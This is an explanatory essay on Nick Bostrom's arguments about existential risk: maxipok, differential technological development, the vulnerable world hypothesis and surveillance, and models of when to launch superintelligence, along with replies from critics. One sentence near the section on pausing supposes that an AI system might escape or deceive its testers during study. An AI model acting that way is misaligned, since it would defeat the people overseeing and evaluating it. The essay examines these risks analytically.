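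Some philosophers doubt that such estimates should guide decisions. Sunstein quotes Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who, if pressed, could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Elster asked whether anyone would consider acting on that number. The same question applies to Bostrom's estimate. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and called this his subjective opinion. But he added that the subject would deserve very serious attention even at about 1 per cent, so his case for studying these risks does not depend on the exact figure.

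He proposed a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. In the original example, without the plague, allowing the machines gives a 99 per cent chance of an okay outcome and forbidding them gives 100 per cent. Maxipok therefore favours a ban, even though 100 million people would die as a result, because humanity could recover from those deaths.

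Taken literally, Bostrom's rule would favour the same ban even if the chance of extinction were one in a million, with only 8,000 expected deaths. But he called it a prima facie suggestion rather than an absolute principle, and acknowledged that morality has other aims. He mainly wanted it to help people set priorities, because he thought they wasted effort on projects that feel good but achieve little.

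Maxipok and maximin both concentrate on disaster, but Bostrom explained why they differ. We can never eliminate every existential risk. For example, a change in the structure of empty space that began in a distant galaxy could reach the Earth at any moment and destroy it. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever we do, so someone who follows maximin should choose whatever is best assuming extinction is coming. Bostrom joked that this means we should all start partying. Under maxipok, the probability of extinction matters, so reducing a risk is worthwhile even if we cannot eliminate it.

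Maxipok is precautionary in the sense that it puts avoiding disaster ahead of ordinary benefits and allows people to act before anyone has proved the danger. But it does not favour restraint by default. Bostrom also counted a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster, so a ban can lower the chance of an okay outcome.

Suppose that, as Bostrom thought possible, humanity faces a 25 per cent chance of existential disaster from other causes. The medical machines would add their own 1 per cent risk but reduce the other danger to 24 per cent. They would therefore raise the chance of an okay outcome from 75 per cent to 0.99 × 0.76, or 75.24 per cent. Under maxipok, releasing them is the better choice, even though they might kill everyone. The decision then depends on a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point, and no one can estimate these risks that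 precisely.

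## Bostrom's forms of restraint: regulation, preemption and the order of inventions

In the example of the medical machines, the government could ban a technology and expect the whole world to obey. Real governments seldom have that much power, especially over technology that people elsewhere want to build. Transhumanists argued about this in 2000, after the computer scientist Bill Joy called for giving up the most dangerous lines of research. Bostrom, who discussed these questions with Joy, published his own proposals two years later.

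### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in his essay for Wired (2000) that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could prove more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. Their products might copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread without limit. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. A nuclear bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, which somebody has to mine or refine, but Joy feared that knowledge alone might soon be enough for mass destruction.

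Joy considered building defences. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might malfunction, as immune systems do, and attack the biosphere itself. He expected the side effects of developing any such shield to be at least as dangerous as the original threat. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

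His main precedent was biological weapons. The United States stopped developing them without waiting for other countries to do the same, because creating them would take enormous effort but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The same reasoning applies to anything that is hard to invent but easy for enemies to copy.

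Joy saw that the precedent was imperfect. The more closely forbidden work resembles legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that people have given it up. Nuclear weapons research was reasonably separate from civilian uses, and inspectors could measure radioactivity. Forbidden and legitimate work are harder to separate in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy therefore expected that verification would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and that people who would lose privacy and trade secrets would strongly resist them.

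### The replies of More and Kurzweil

Max More answered Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (May 2000). He thought that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military advantages, and that if only responsible people gave them up, only irresponsible people would have them. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and to work on defences against their misuse. He also thought that forcing people to relinquish them would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia.

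More granted that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it drastically reduced the chance of extinction and required little sacrifice. But he thought it had practically no chance of success and would leave everyone whom the technologies might have cured to suffer. This disagreement is mostly about facts, but evidence about enforcement could not settle all of it, because More also said that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved our odds of survival. He found mere survival inadequate and also valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits.

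Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, was closer to Joy. He shared Joy's fears, had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, and thought they disagreed only about how broad relinquishment should be. Nanotechnology, for example, results from miniaturization in many industries at once, and Kurzweil argued that abandoning the whole field would drive it underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise.

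Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Under one guideline, from Drexler's Foresight Institute, engineers would not build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Another would require machines to get their copying instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying them. Max More accepted voluntary limits of this kind too. Kurzweil also wanted oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

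Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. He estimated that the damage they did was worth less than a thousandth of the benefits of computers and networks. He admitted that viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill. This may be true, but people built their defences against computer viruses by studying the ones that got through, and they might not survive the first nanotechnological attack to study it.

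### Bostrom's argument of 2002

Bostrom agreed with Joy about the size of the danger and with More that a lasting ban would probably fail.

1. If a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop people from developing it. This holds at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and if the technology does not require rare materials or large factories.
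2. A ban on such a technology will therefore be imperfect.
3. For some technologies an imperfect ban is good enough, but for others a single breach could be terminal.
4. In the terminal cases, a ban cannot keep humanity safe for good.
5. People can, however, influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive.
6. They should therefore try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them.

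Bostrom's example of a ban that can tolerate some breaches is one on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. If a twentieth of the factories cheat, the ban still prevents most of the damage. But suppose, using invented figures, that twenty laboratories could each build a nanobot that destroys the biosphere, and that each year, each has a 2 per cent chance of breaking a ban on building it. The chance that they all comply is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, for one year, and 0.98^200, or about 2 per cent, for ten years. The ban might delay disaster a little, but relying on it for long would be reckless.

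The first step matters most, and Bostrom limited it to "today's world". Governments might be able to enforce a ban if they could see what every laboratory was doing, a possibility he returned to in 2019.

### Limits on assemblers, and force as a last resort

Bostrom considered a hypothetical case in which a leading laboratory has just made the first *assembler*, a device that can build a wide range of objects to atomic precision from a design, some chemicals and a supply of energy. Designs for destructive nanobots may already be on the internet, and a reliable defence is much harder to build. Most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers of their own. Bostrom concluded that sooner or later somebody would use one to destroy the biosphere.

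He proposed limits on what people could do with assemblers, not a ban on them. Governments would monitor compliance thoroughly and keep the limits in place until they had deployed reliable defences. This is precautionary because the restrictions come before any harm. It differs from the Wingspread Statement, under which a firm could go ahead once it had shown that its activity was safe. Under his proposal, a firm might prove that its own assembler was harmless and still have to obey the limits, because the danger comes from what other people would do with the same technology.

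Some countries might refuse to join, as More had predicted. More, who wanted every restriction on innovators justified, proposed staying ahead of them. Bostrom proposed that other states make them join, first through persuasion and pressure and, if these failed, through force or the threat of it. In the extreme case, he would treat a government's decision to go ahead without adequate regulation as an act of aggression that justified an attack, even if it had attacked nobody. The force should be no greater than necessary, and it might be right to compensate the country's people afterwards.

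The argument for preemption depends heavily on how certain the danger is. In the hypothetical case, everyone can predict what will happen if assemblers spread. Real governments would know less, and some might use the argument as a pretext for attacking a rival. Bostrom reserved preemption for cases where inaction would probably lead to existential catastrophe, but a government that wanted to attack would estimate that probability itself.

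### The order of inventions

Bostrom called the policy in the sixth step *differential technological development*. In biology, it means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying the development of biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it means deploying defences before many independent powers have the means of attack.

Suppose that destructive nanobots will become available in 20 years and a defence against them in 30, with a 5 per cent chance each year in between that someone will release them. These figures are again invented.

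| Policy | Attack possible in | Defence ready in | Chance of surviving the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 years | 30 years | 60% |
| Delay everything by ten years | 30 years | 40 years | 60% |
| Delay the means of attack by four years | 24 years | 30 years | 74% |
| Also bring the defence forward by four years | 24 years | 26 years | 90% |

Delaying everything equally would leave the gap at ten years, so it would help only if people used the extra time to become better at preventing attacks. Both More and Vitalik Buterin, whose later d/acc proposal favours defensive technologies, could support bringing the defence forward. Delaying the means of attack is harder to reconcile with More's principle, particularly if the same invention would also cure diseases.

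#### Whether attack and defence can be separated

This policy assumes that people can advance protective technologies without advancing dangerous ones. Kurzweil thought the benefits and risks of technology were deeply entangled. He quoted a passage by Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, on how progress in medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, computing and other fields. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski about the entanglement but rejected his conclusion that we should abandon modern technology.

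An awkward example in Bostrom's own paper is a pest-control project that looked harmless but whose published results were useful to anyone who wanted to make a weapon. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier, and the researchers quickly published their results.

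Still, the policy does not require complete separation. Suppose research that brings the defence forward by four years also brings the means of attack forward by one. The gap shrinks from ten years to seven, so the research is worth doing. If it instead brings the means of attack forward by five years, the gap grows to eleven and the research makes things worse.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that it is unclear how anyone could reliably tell, years or decades ahead, which technologies will be riskier. They also ask why adjusting the speed of many connected technologies across the world should be easier than banning the dangerous ones.

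Their first objection is strong against any plan to steer technology as a whole, but weaker against choices about particular technologies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom advised researchers not to work on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build. Better air filters and earlier detection of epidemics, by contrast, are of little use to an attacker. DNA synthesis machines are a harder case because they are useful for both medicine and weapons. Bostrom suggested restricting sales of the machines and having a few closely monitored companies sell synthesis as a service.

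The second objection partly rests on a false contrast between bans and differential development. If governments ban a dangerous technology while research on defences continues, they change the order of inventions. The two approaches conflict only when the ban is meant to be permanent or also stops the defensive work.

### Why Bostrom wanted superintelligence early

In 2002 Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, even though he feared a badly programmed one. He reasoned that we would have to face its dangers at some point, and that its arrival would reduce other dangers. A superintelligence could advise on policy. It would also speed up nanotechnology, and so shorten the period between the first destructive nanobots and adequate defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception would be if it were important to reach superintelligence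 by uploading human minds, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk if people manage it alone but only 5 per cent if a superintelligence helps them. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent.

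The weak point is the assumption that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If its makers need time to learn how to give it safe goals, hurrying will increase the risk. In this example, superintelligence should still come first if hurrying raises its risk to 20 per cent, but not if it raises the risk above about 24 per cent. The recommendation also depends on nanotechnology being a serious and fairly near danger, so someone who expects destructive nanobots only in the distant future, or never, has much less reason to hurry.

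### Why restraint has to end

Permanent restraint could itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which includes a crunch, in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. One of the causes he listed was "technological arrest," meaning that the technical difficulties might prove too great. He classed a deliberate halt separately, under misguided world government, and imagined a religious or ecological movement that comes to rule the world and uses surveillance or mind control to stay in power.

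A transhumanist could still consistently call for restraint. Bostrom wanted to slow certain technologies so that humanity would live to enjoy the rest. He could therefore support a temporary limit on assemblers, but not a permanent end to technological progress, which would defeat that aim. However, he thought crunches were much less likely than sudden extinction, and he did not want them to dominate people's thinking unless progress slowed substantially.

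Some restraints can be permanent. Nobody needs biological weapons to become posthuman, so Bostrom could support Joy's treaties forever. The time limit matters for general technologies such as assemblers and AI, which could transform humanity as well as destroy it.

It is less clear that restraint on these technologies would end. Bostrom would keep the limits on assemblers until reliable defences were in place, but defence may always be harder than attack. Enforcing the limits also requires monitoring and international authority, which a movement opposed to progress could use to stop it permanently. Bostrom recommended developing surveillance in the same paper where he worried that rulers could use it to stop progress. He hoped citizens would be able to monitor the agencies watching them.

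### The vulnerable world

In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). He considered the possibility that the urn also contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys any civilization that discovers it.

Bostrom's main example begins with the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, but nobody knew this beforehand. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, any angry student could have destroyed a city. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but Bostrom thought many cities would still have been destroyed.

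According to Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Devastation includes anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, so the hypothesis also covers catastrophes far short of extinction.

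Different technologies would call for different remedies.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Surveillance good enough to stop virtually every attempt |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | A nuclear strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | A global authority able to disarm states |
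| Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | A much worse form of global warming | A global authority able to make every state do its part |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by everyone who might try it |

A precautionary principle that binds only one of several competing governments may achieve little. Bostrom imagined that the physicists preparing the first atomic test had calculated a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to find out whether the danger was real. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would accept the risk and get the bomb first.

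Bostrom thought humanity could not realistically give up technological development altogether. He still recommended differential development, but admitted that it cannot solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection for a long time. Changing people's motives would not do much either. If one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon, a world of 8 billion would contain about 8,000 such people, and halving their number would leave 4,000.

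This led him to surveillance through a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, and software passes anything suspicious to officers who can send the police. He calculated that at 140 dollars per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. It might have to be built in advance, because there might be only days or hours between a dangerous discovery and its first use, too little time for a government to build it.

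In 2002, Bostrom mostly proposed narrower measures, in which governments would limit a known technology until a defence was ready. His 2019 paper describes a standing system that would protect against technologies nobody has thought of yet. He still wanted invention to continue, and thought research would be safe even in a vulnerable world if there were effective policing and global governance. Max More valued both technological progress and individual freedom, whereas Bostrom considered giving up a great deal of that freedom to keep the progress.

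#### How far he endorsed surveillance

Cremer and Kemp go too far in describing Bostrom as arguing for the need for extreme surveillance and policing. He listed serious dangers in such a system, including despotism and conformity, and explicitly gave no judgement on whether the benefits outweigh them. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended him a little too generously by pointing out that he called mass surveillance necessary only if a particular kind of catastrophic technology appears. Bostrom also wrote that *any* general capacity to deal with such inventions would require worldwide surveillance in real time, and he counted this as a considerable reason to build it, which becomes stronger the more probable the hypothesis is.

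The economist Robin Hanson was not convinced that technology is making the world more vulnerable, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018) he also warned of the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. Bostrom considered it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If the hypothesis is unlikely to be true, the case for surveillance is weak, but the danger that a government will abuse the surveillance system remains.

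Cremer and Kemp give historical grounds for taking that danger seriously. Governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended, which suggests that a system of control meant to be temporary may last longer than intended. In the United States, the threat of nuclear war led to much greater secrecy and gave the president sole power to launch an attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The study does not show that the powers caused the deaths, since badly run governments may be both more authoritarian and worse at rescuing people.

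Bostrom answered that a system could require several independent bodies to approve any use of it, and could reveal only the information an official legitimately needs. He added that a government that builds it carefully in calm times may produce something less oppressive than one that builds it in a panic after an attack. This second answer assumes that somebody will build it anyway. If no black ball ever appears, the careful system may be the only one ever built.

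### The charge of a techno-utopian goal

Cremer and Kemp's broadest criticism is that the definition of existential risk rests on three uncommon beliefs: transhumanism, the utilitarian aim of creating as much well-being as possible, and the view that effects on the far future matter most. They call this combination the "techno-utopian approach". When Cremer and Kemp (2021) posted the first version of their paper, Cremer belonged to the same Oxford institute as Bostrom.

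Bostrom's definition of existential disaster covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone next year and a future in which humanity lives for a billion years in peace and equality, without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find it strange to put the two in one category. They add that the definition rules out the safest options in advance. If failing to develop powerful technologies counts as an existential disaster, nobody who accepts the definition can recommend giving them up for good, however dangerous they are.

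Cremer and Kemp are right that the definition is not neutral, and Bostrom did not hide this. They prefer his openness to the vagueness of later definitions based on humanity's "potential", since readers can see his values and reject them. They also acknowledge that an unpopular view may be correct, but argue that people who do not share it should have a say in which risks are taken on their behalf.

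A defender of Bostrom can reply that his case for restraint does not depend on the disputed half of the definition. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be terrible has reason to limit assemblers and to develop defences first. The claim that bans on lucrative technologies eventually fail also supports his case against permanent bans, and it does not assume that becoming posthuman is valuable.

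Cremer and Kemp dispute that claim too, as a form of technological determinism. Their counterexample is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention seems to have curtailed further research. This shows that states can agree to abandon a military technology. But Bostrom's premise was about technologies with large commercial potential, and lengthening a monsoon to disrupt supplies has little. Joy's examples, biological and chemical weapons, have the same limitation. Bostrom also did not think that people must build whatever they can. He would have liked uranium enrichment to become harder and more expensive, which would be technological regress.

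Someone who rejects the transhumanist half of the definition can therefore keep nearly all of Bostrom's argument for restraint, but loses one of his reasons for eventually lifting the restraints. Even if governments could enforce limits on assemblers without oppressing anyone, Bostrom would want to lift any limits that kept humanity from becoming posthuman, once reliable defences were ready. Someone who wanted only to prevent extinction could leave those limits in place permanently.

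## What delay costs, and whether the cost can outweigh the risk

While governments hold a technology back, people go on dying of old age and disease. A transhumanist who expects the technology to cure both will see these deaths as a harm of restraint, and More's principle requires decision makers to count such harms in full. Bostrom wrote in his 2002 paper that existential risks do not currently make any living creature suffer, but in a footnote he allowed an exception for anyone who thinks a posthuman future is desirable largely because many people now alive would be part of it. On that view, the 150,000 deaths a day are part of an ongoing and potentially existential disaster.

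Nick Bostrom used the term "shriek" for a disaster in which humanity becomes posthuman but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 550 million people would die during a ten-year delay.

Whether those deaths can justify haste depends on whose welfare counts. The *person-affecting view* counts only people who exist now, while the *impersonal view* also counts people who might come to exist. Bostrom has calculated the cost of delay on both views and reached very different results.

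### Why the impersonal view puts safety first

On the impersonal view, delay looks at first like an enormous loss. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from the idea that very advanced technology could support a vast population living happily around other stars. Until people settle there, those stars' energy goes unused. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the roughly 10^13 stars in our local supercluster could support 10^23 people at once. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay loses about 10^14 potential lives, or a hundred trillion.

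Yet he concluded that utilitarians should maximize the safety of technological development rather than its pace, because a delay loses only the years it lasts, while extinction loses the entire future. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of that future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves, in expectation, a hundredth of it, or ten million years. Someone who counts all possible people equally should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years in exchange for that reduction in risk.

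Many writers now use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *astronomical waste* suggests calling that idea "astronomical stakes", which would leave Bostrom's phrase for the loss from delay.

The argument for safety works because future people can enjoy the benefits even if those benefits arrive late, but people alive today would not live through a delay of ten million years. Bostrom noted in the same paper that anyone who cares only about existing people has to weigh the risk that those people die of old age against the risk that they die in a disaster.

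### Launching now or never

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) tried to calculate that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die soon without the operation. He preferred this to other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He put the number of people who now die each day at 170,000. He took the person-affecting view throughout and set aside what he called "arcane" questions, such as whether we live in a simulation.

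In Bostrom's first model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of just over 30. Bostrom supposed that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

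If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching raises life expectancy if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

The general formula also allows for the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be how good a year of life is before and after. Launching is better if

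*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

With a constant yearly risk of death *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so *m*₁/*m*₀ equals 40/1,400 in the first example. If people gained only 20 years but life became twice as good, the limit would be 1 − 40/(2 × 60), or 67 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is easy to misread. If launching carries a 90 per cent risk that everyone dies immediately, it still gives people an expected 140 years. When a commenter described such a risk as acceptable under the model, Bostrom replied that this description would be highly misleading, because the model covers only life expectancy.

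It also values the thirteen-hundredth year of a life as much as the coming year. Few people think this way, so Bostrom added a discount rate, which gives a year less weight the further away it is. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years now, while one of 40 years is worth about 18. He also allowed for risk aversion by assuming that extra years matter less to someone who already expects many. Few people, for example, would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die at once.

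Putting his medium values into his formulas changes the limit considerably:

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| The same, and life becomes twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | 61% |

These limits are still far higher than most people would expect. But they come from comparing launching superintelligence only with never launching it, and most people who want to delay it hope to make it safer in the meantime.

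### How long to wait

The second model allows for this. People have a 2.5 per cent (1/40) chance of dying in each year before the launch, while safety research reduces the risk of launching by a fixed proportion every year. If that proportion is a tenth, a 20 per cent risk falls to 18 per cent after a year. If the launch happens now, 80 of every 100 people can expect to survive it. If it happens in a year, two or three of the 100 will have died of other causes, but the rest will each have an 82 per cent chance of surviving the launch.

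| Risk of launching now | Survivors per 100 if launched now | Survivors per 100 if launched in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 93 |
| 20% | 80 | 80 |
| 50% | 50 | 54 |

Waiting a year is a mistake at 5 per cent, makes almost no difference at 20 and is worthwhile at 50. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching now and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it (−ln 0.9, or about 0.105, for a tenth a year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. A risk of 20 per cent gives a wait of about eight months, and a risk of 50 per cent gives 9.4 years.

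A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but does not make the eventual launch safer. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, people should stop waiting once it reaches about 18.6 per cent, whether it began at 20 per cent or 95. This is slightly higher than the one-in-six risk of death in Russian roulette. Bostrom defends accepting it by arguing that the patient, unlike a roulette player, cannot survive by refusing the gamble.

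The speed of research has a less obvious effect. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a table of waiting times, from which the following figures for a starting risk of 80 per cent come:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | None |
| 1% | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when research progresses slowly, but still fast enough for waiting to bring some benefit. If research achieves almost nothing, people gain little by waiting for it, and if it moves very fast, they need not wait long.

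Discounting, better lives and risk aversion alter the waiting times as well. With progress of a tenth a year, the results are:

| Assumptions | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| The same, and life becomes twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
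| The same, with moderate risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because an early launch endangers the next few decades, which count almost fully, for the sake of distant centuries that hardly count. If life after the launch would be far better, discounting shortens the wait, since impatient people want that life sooner. Risk aversion also lengthens the wait, but not dramatically. With Bostrom's medium level of risk aversion, someone who starts from a 50 per cent risk would still launch once it had fallen to about 21 per cent.

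Bostrom concluded that the best delay is usually less than ten years. That conclusion is less secure when research is slow. If research reduces an 80 per cent risk by only 1 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the best delay from 14 years to 76, by which time about 85 per cent of the people in the model would have died.

The model also overestimates how many people die during a short delay. A yearly risk of 2.5 per cent means 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent. This is because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die several decades from now. A decision about waiting one more year depends on the deaths in that year. If we use the actual death rate, people should keep waiting until the risk falls to about 6 per cent instead of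 18.6. Starting from 20 per cent, that takes roughly ten years instead of eight months. There is still a case for launching eventually after this correction, but the case for hurrying is much weaker. In a note at the top of the online version, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### Fast to capability, then a short pause

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use it to help with their work. They would eventually run out of easy improvements.

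In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away and launching it today would carry a 50 per cent risk. Research reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year until the system exists, leaving it at 39 per cent. Once it exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for nearly four months and then by 25 per cent over the following year, to 20 per cent. After that, progress returns to 5 per cent a year and another year of waiting would remove only about one percentage point, so the best pause is 1.3 years.

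Bostrom then asked what people should do if they could also speed up the first stage. In this scenario they should skip its five years, if that were possible, and still pause for 1.3 years, launching at a risk of 26 per cent instead of 20. Existing people would benefit overall, because fewer would die waiting. On the impersonal view this is a terrible choice, because it adds about 6 percentage points to the risk of losing humanity's whole future just to begin that future five years earlier.

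Bostrom's recommendation, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down. It depends on research speeding up once the system exists. This is plausible, but he chose the rates for illustration. The model also places all the danger of the AI itself at the launch. If a system could escape or deceive its testers while they were studying it, part of the danger would come before the pause had done any good.

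He did consider that people might not know how risky their system is. In another model they test it repeatedly, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if it keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 per cent to 20.6. In another it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4 per cent to 16.9. Testing is useful even in the second case, because people spend less time waiting to launch systems that are probably safe. But it helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

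The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill may not live through a ten-year delay, and someone whose life is miserable has less to lose. Bostrom therefore argued that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. He also considered the view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life, which would give more weight to the young and favour a later launch. He rejected it, partly because people's reluctance to live much longer may reflect the illness and loneliness of old age today. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

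### How a pause can do harm

In all these models, somebody can choose the date, but in reality nobody controls it. Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could make things worse.

Some costs of delay depend on when the pause happens. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would be useful. Computers and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends, before society has had any practice with weaker systems. Meanwhile, people remain exposed to dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced.

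Other dangers come from evasion and enforcement. Developers may move to less cooperative countries or work in secret. An exemption for national security could shift research into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. Strict enforcement might prevent this, but it requires a powerful system of control that could become totalitarian.

A campaign can also fail politically. If people warn of disaster and none occurs, the public may ignore them next time. Some campaigners may turn to violence, and AI companies may unite against their critics and sideline safety researchers. A badly designed law could burden useful applications without reducing the main risk.

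Finally, a temporary pause may become permanent, an outcome Bostrom counts as an existential disaster. Each time the launch date arrives, people may prefer to put it off a little longer. The officials who decide are also unlikely to be very old or very ill, so each new group may have a personal interest in waiting.

The dangers vary with who imposes the pause:

| Kind of pause | How it might end | Main weakness |
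|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | The lead may be only a few months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | Officials lift it | Bureaucracy, military exemptions, and a pause that lasts too long |
| Many governments agree on a prohibition | The parties agree to lift it | A permanent ban if enforcement is strict, cheating if it is not |

Bostrom finds the first kind relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends on its own. But he reports that any developer's current lead is only a few months, while the best pause in the five-year scenario lasts 1.3 years. Developers following his advice would therefore probably need an agreement with their rivals or help from a government. He suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI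 centres are idle. Somebody would have to prepare such an agreement before the system existed, because the first few months of the pause are the most valuable.

The list is a useful check on any proposal to stop AI, and much of it fits More's views. But it doesn't show that pauses are harmful on balance. Bostrom gives no probabilities, and some of the dangers are unlikely to occur together, since an enforcement system too weak to stop cheating is unlikely to be totalitarian. He mentions only briefly that a failed campaign might still do good, for instance by bringing more money to safety research. An even-handed assessment would also have to list the ways haste can backfire.

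### Objections and replies

Most critics accept the arithmetic but reject something that Bostrom put into it.

#### Future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the premise that only people alive today count. He considers Bostrom one of the main influences on his thinking about AI, and was surprised that Bostrom left out the future generations that had been central to Bostrom's earlier work. Commenters on the online version added that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

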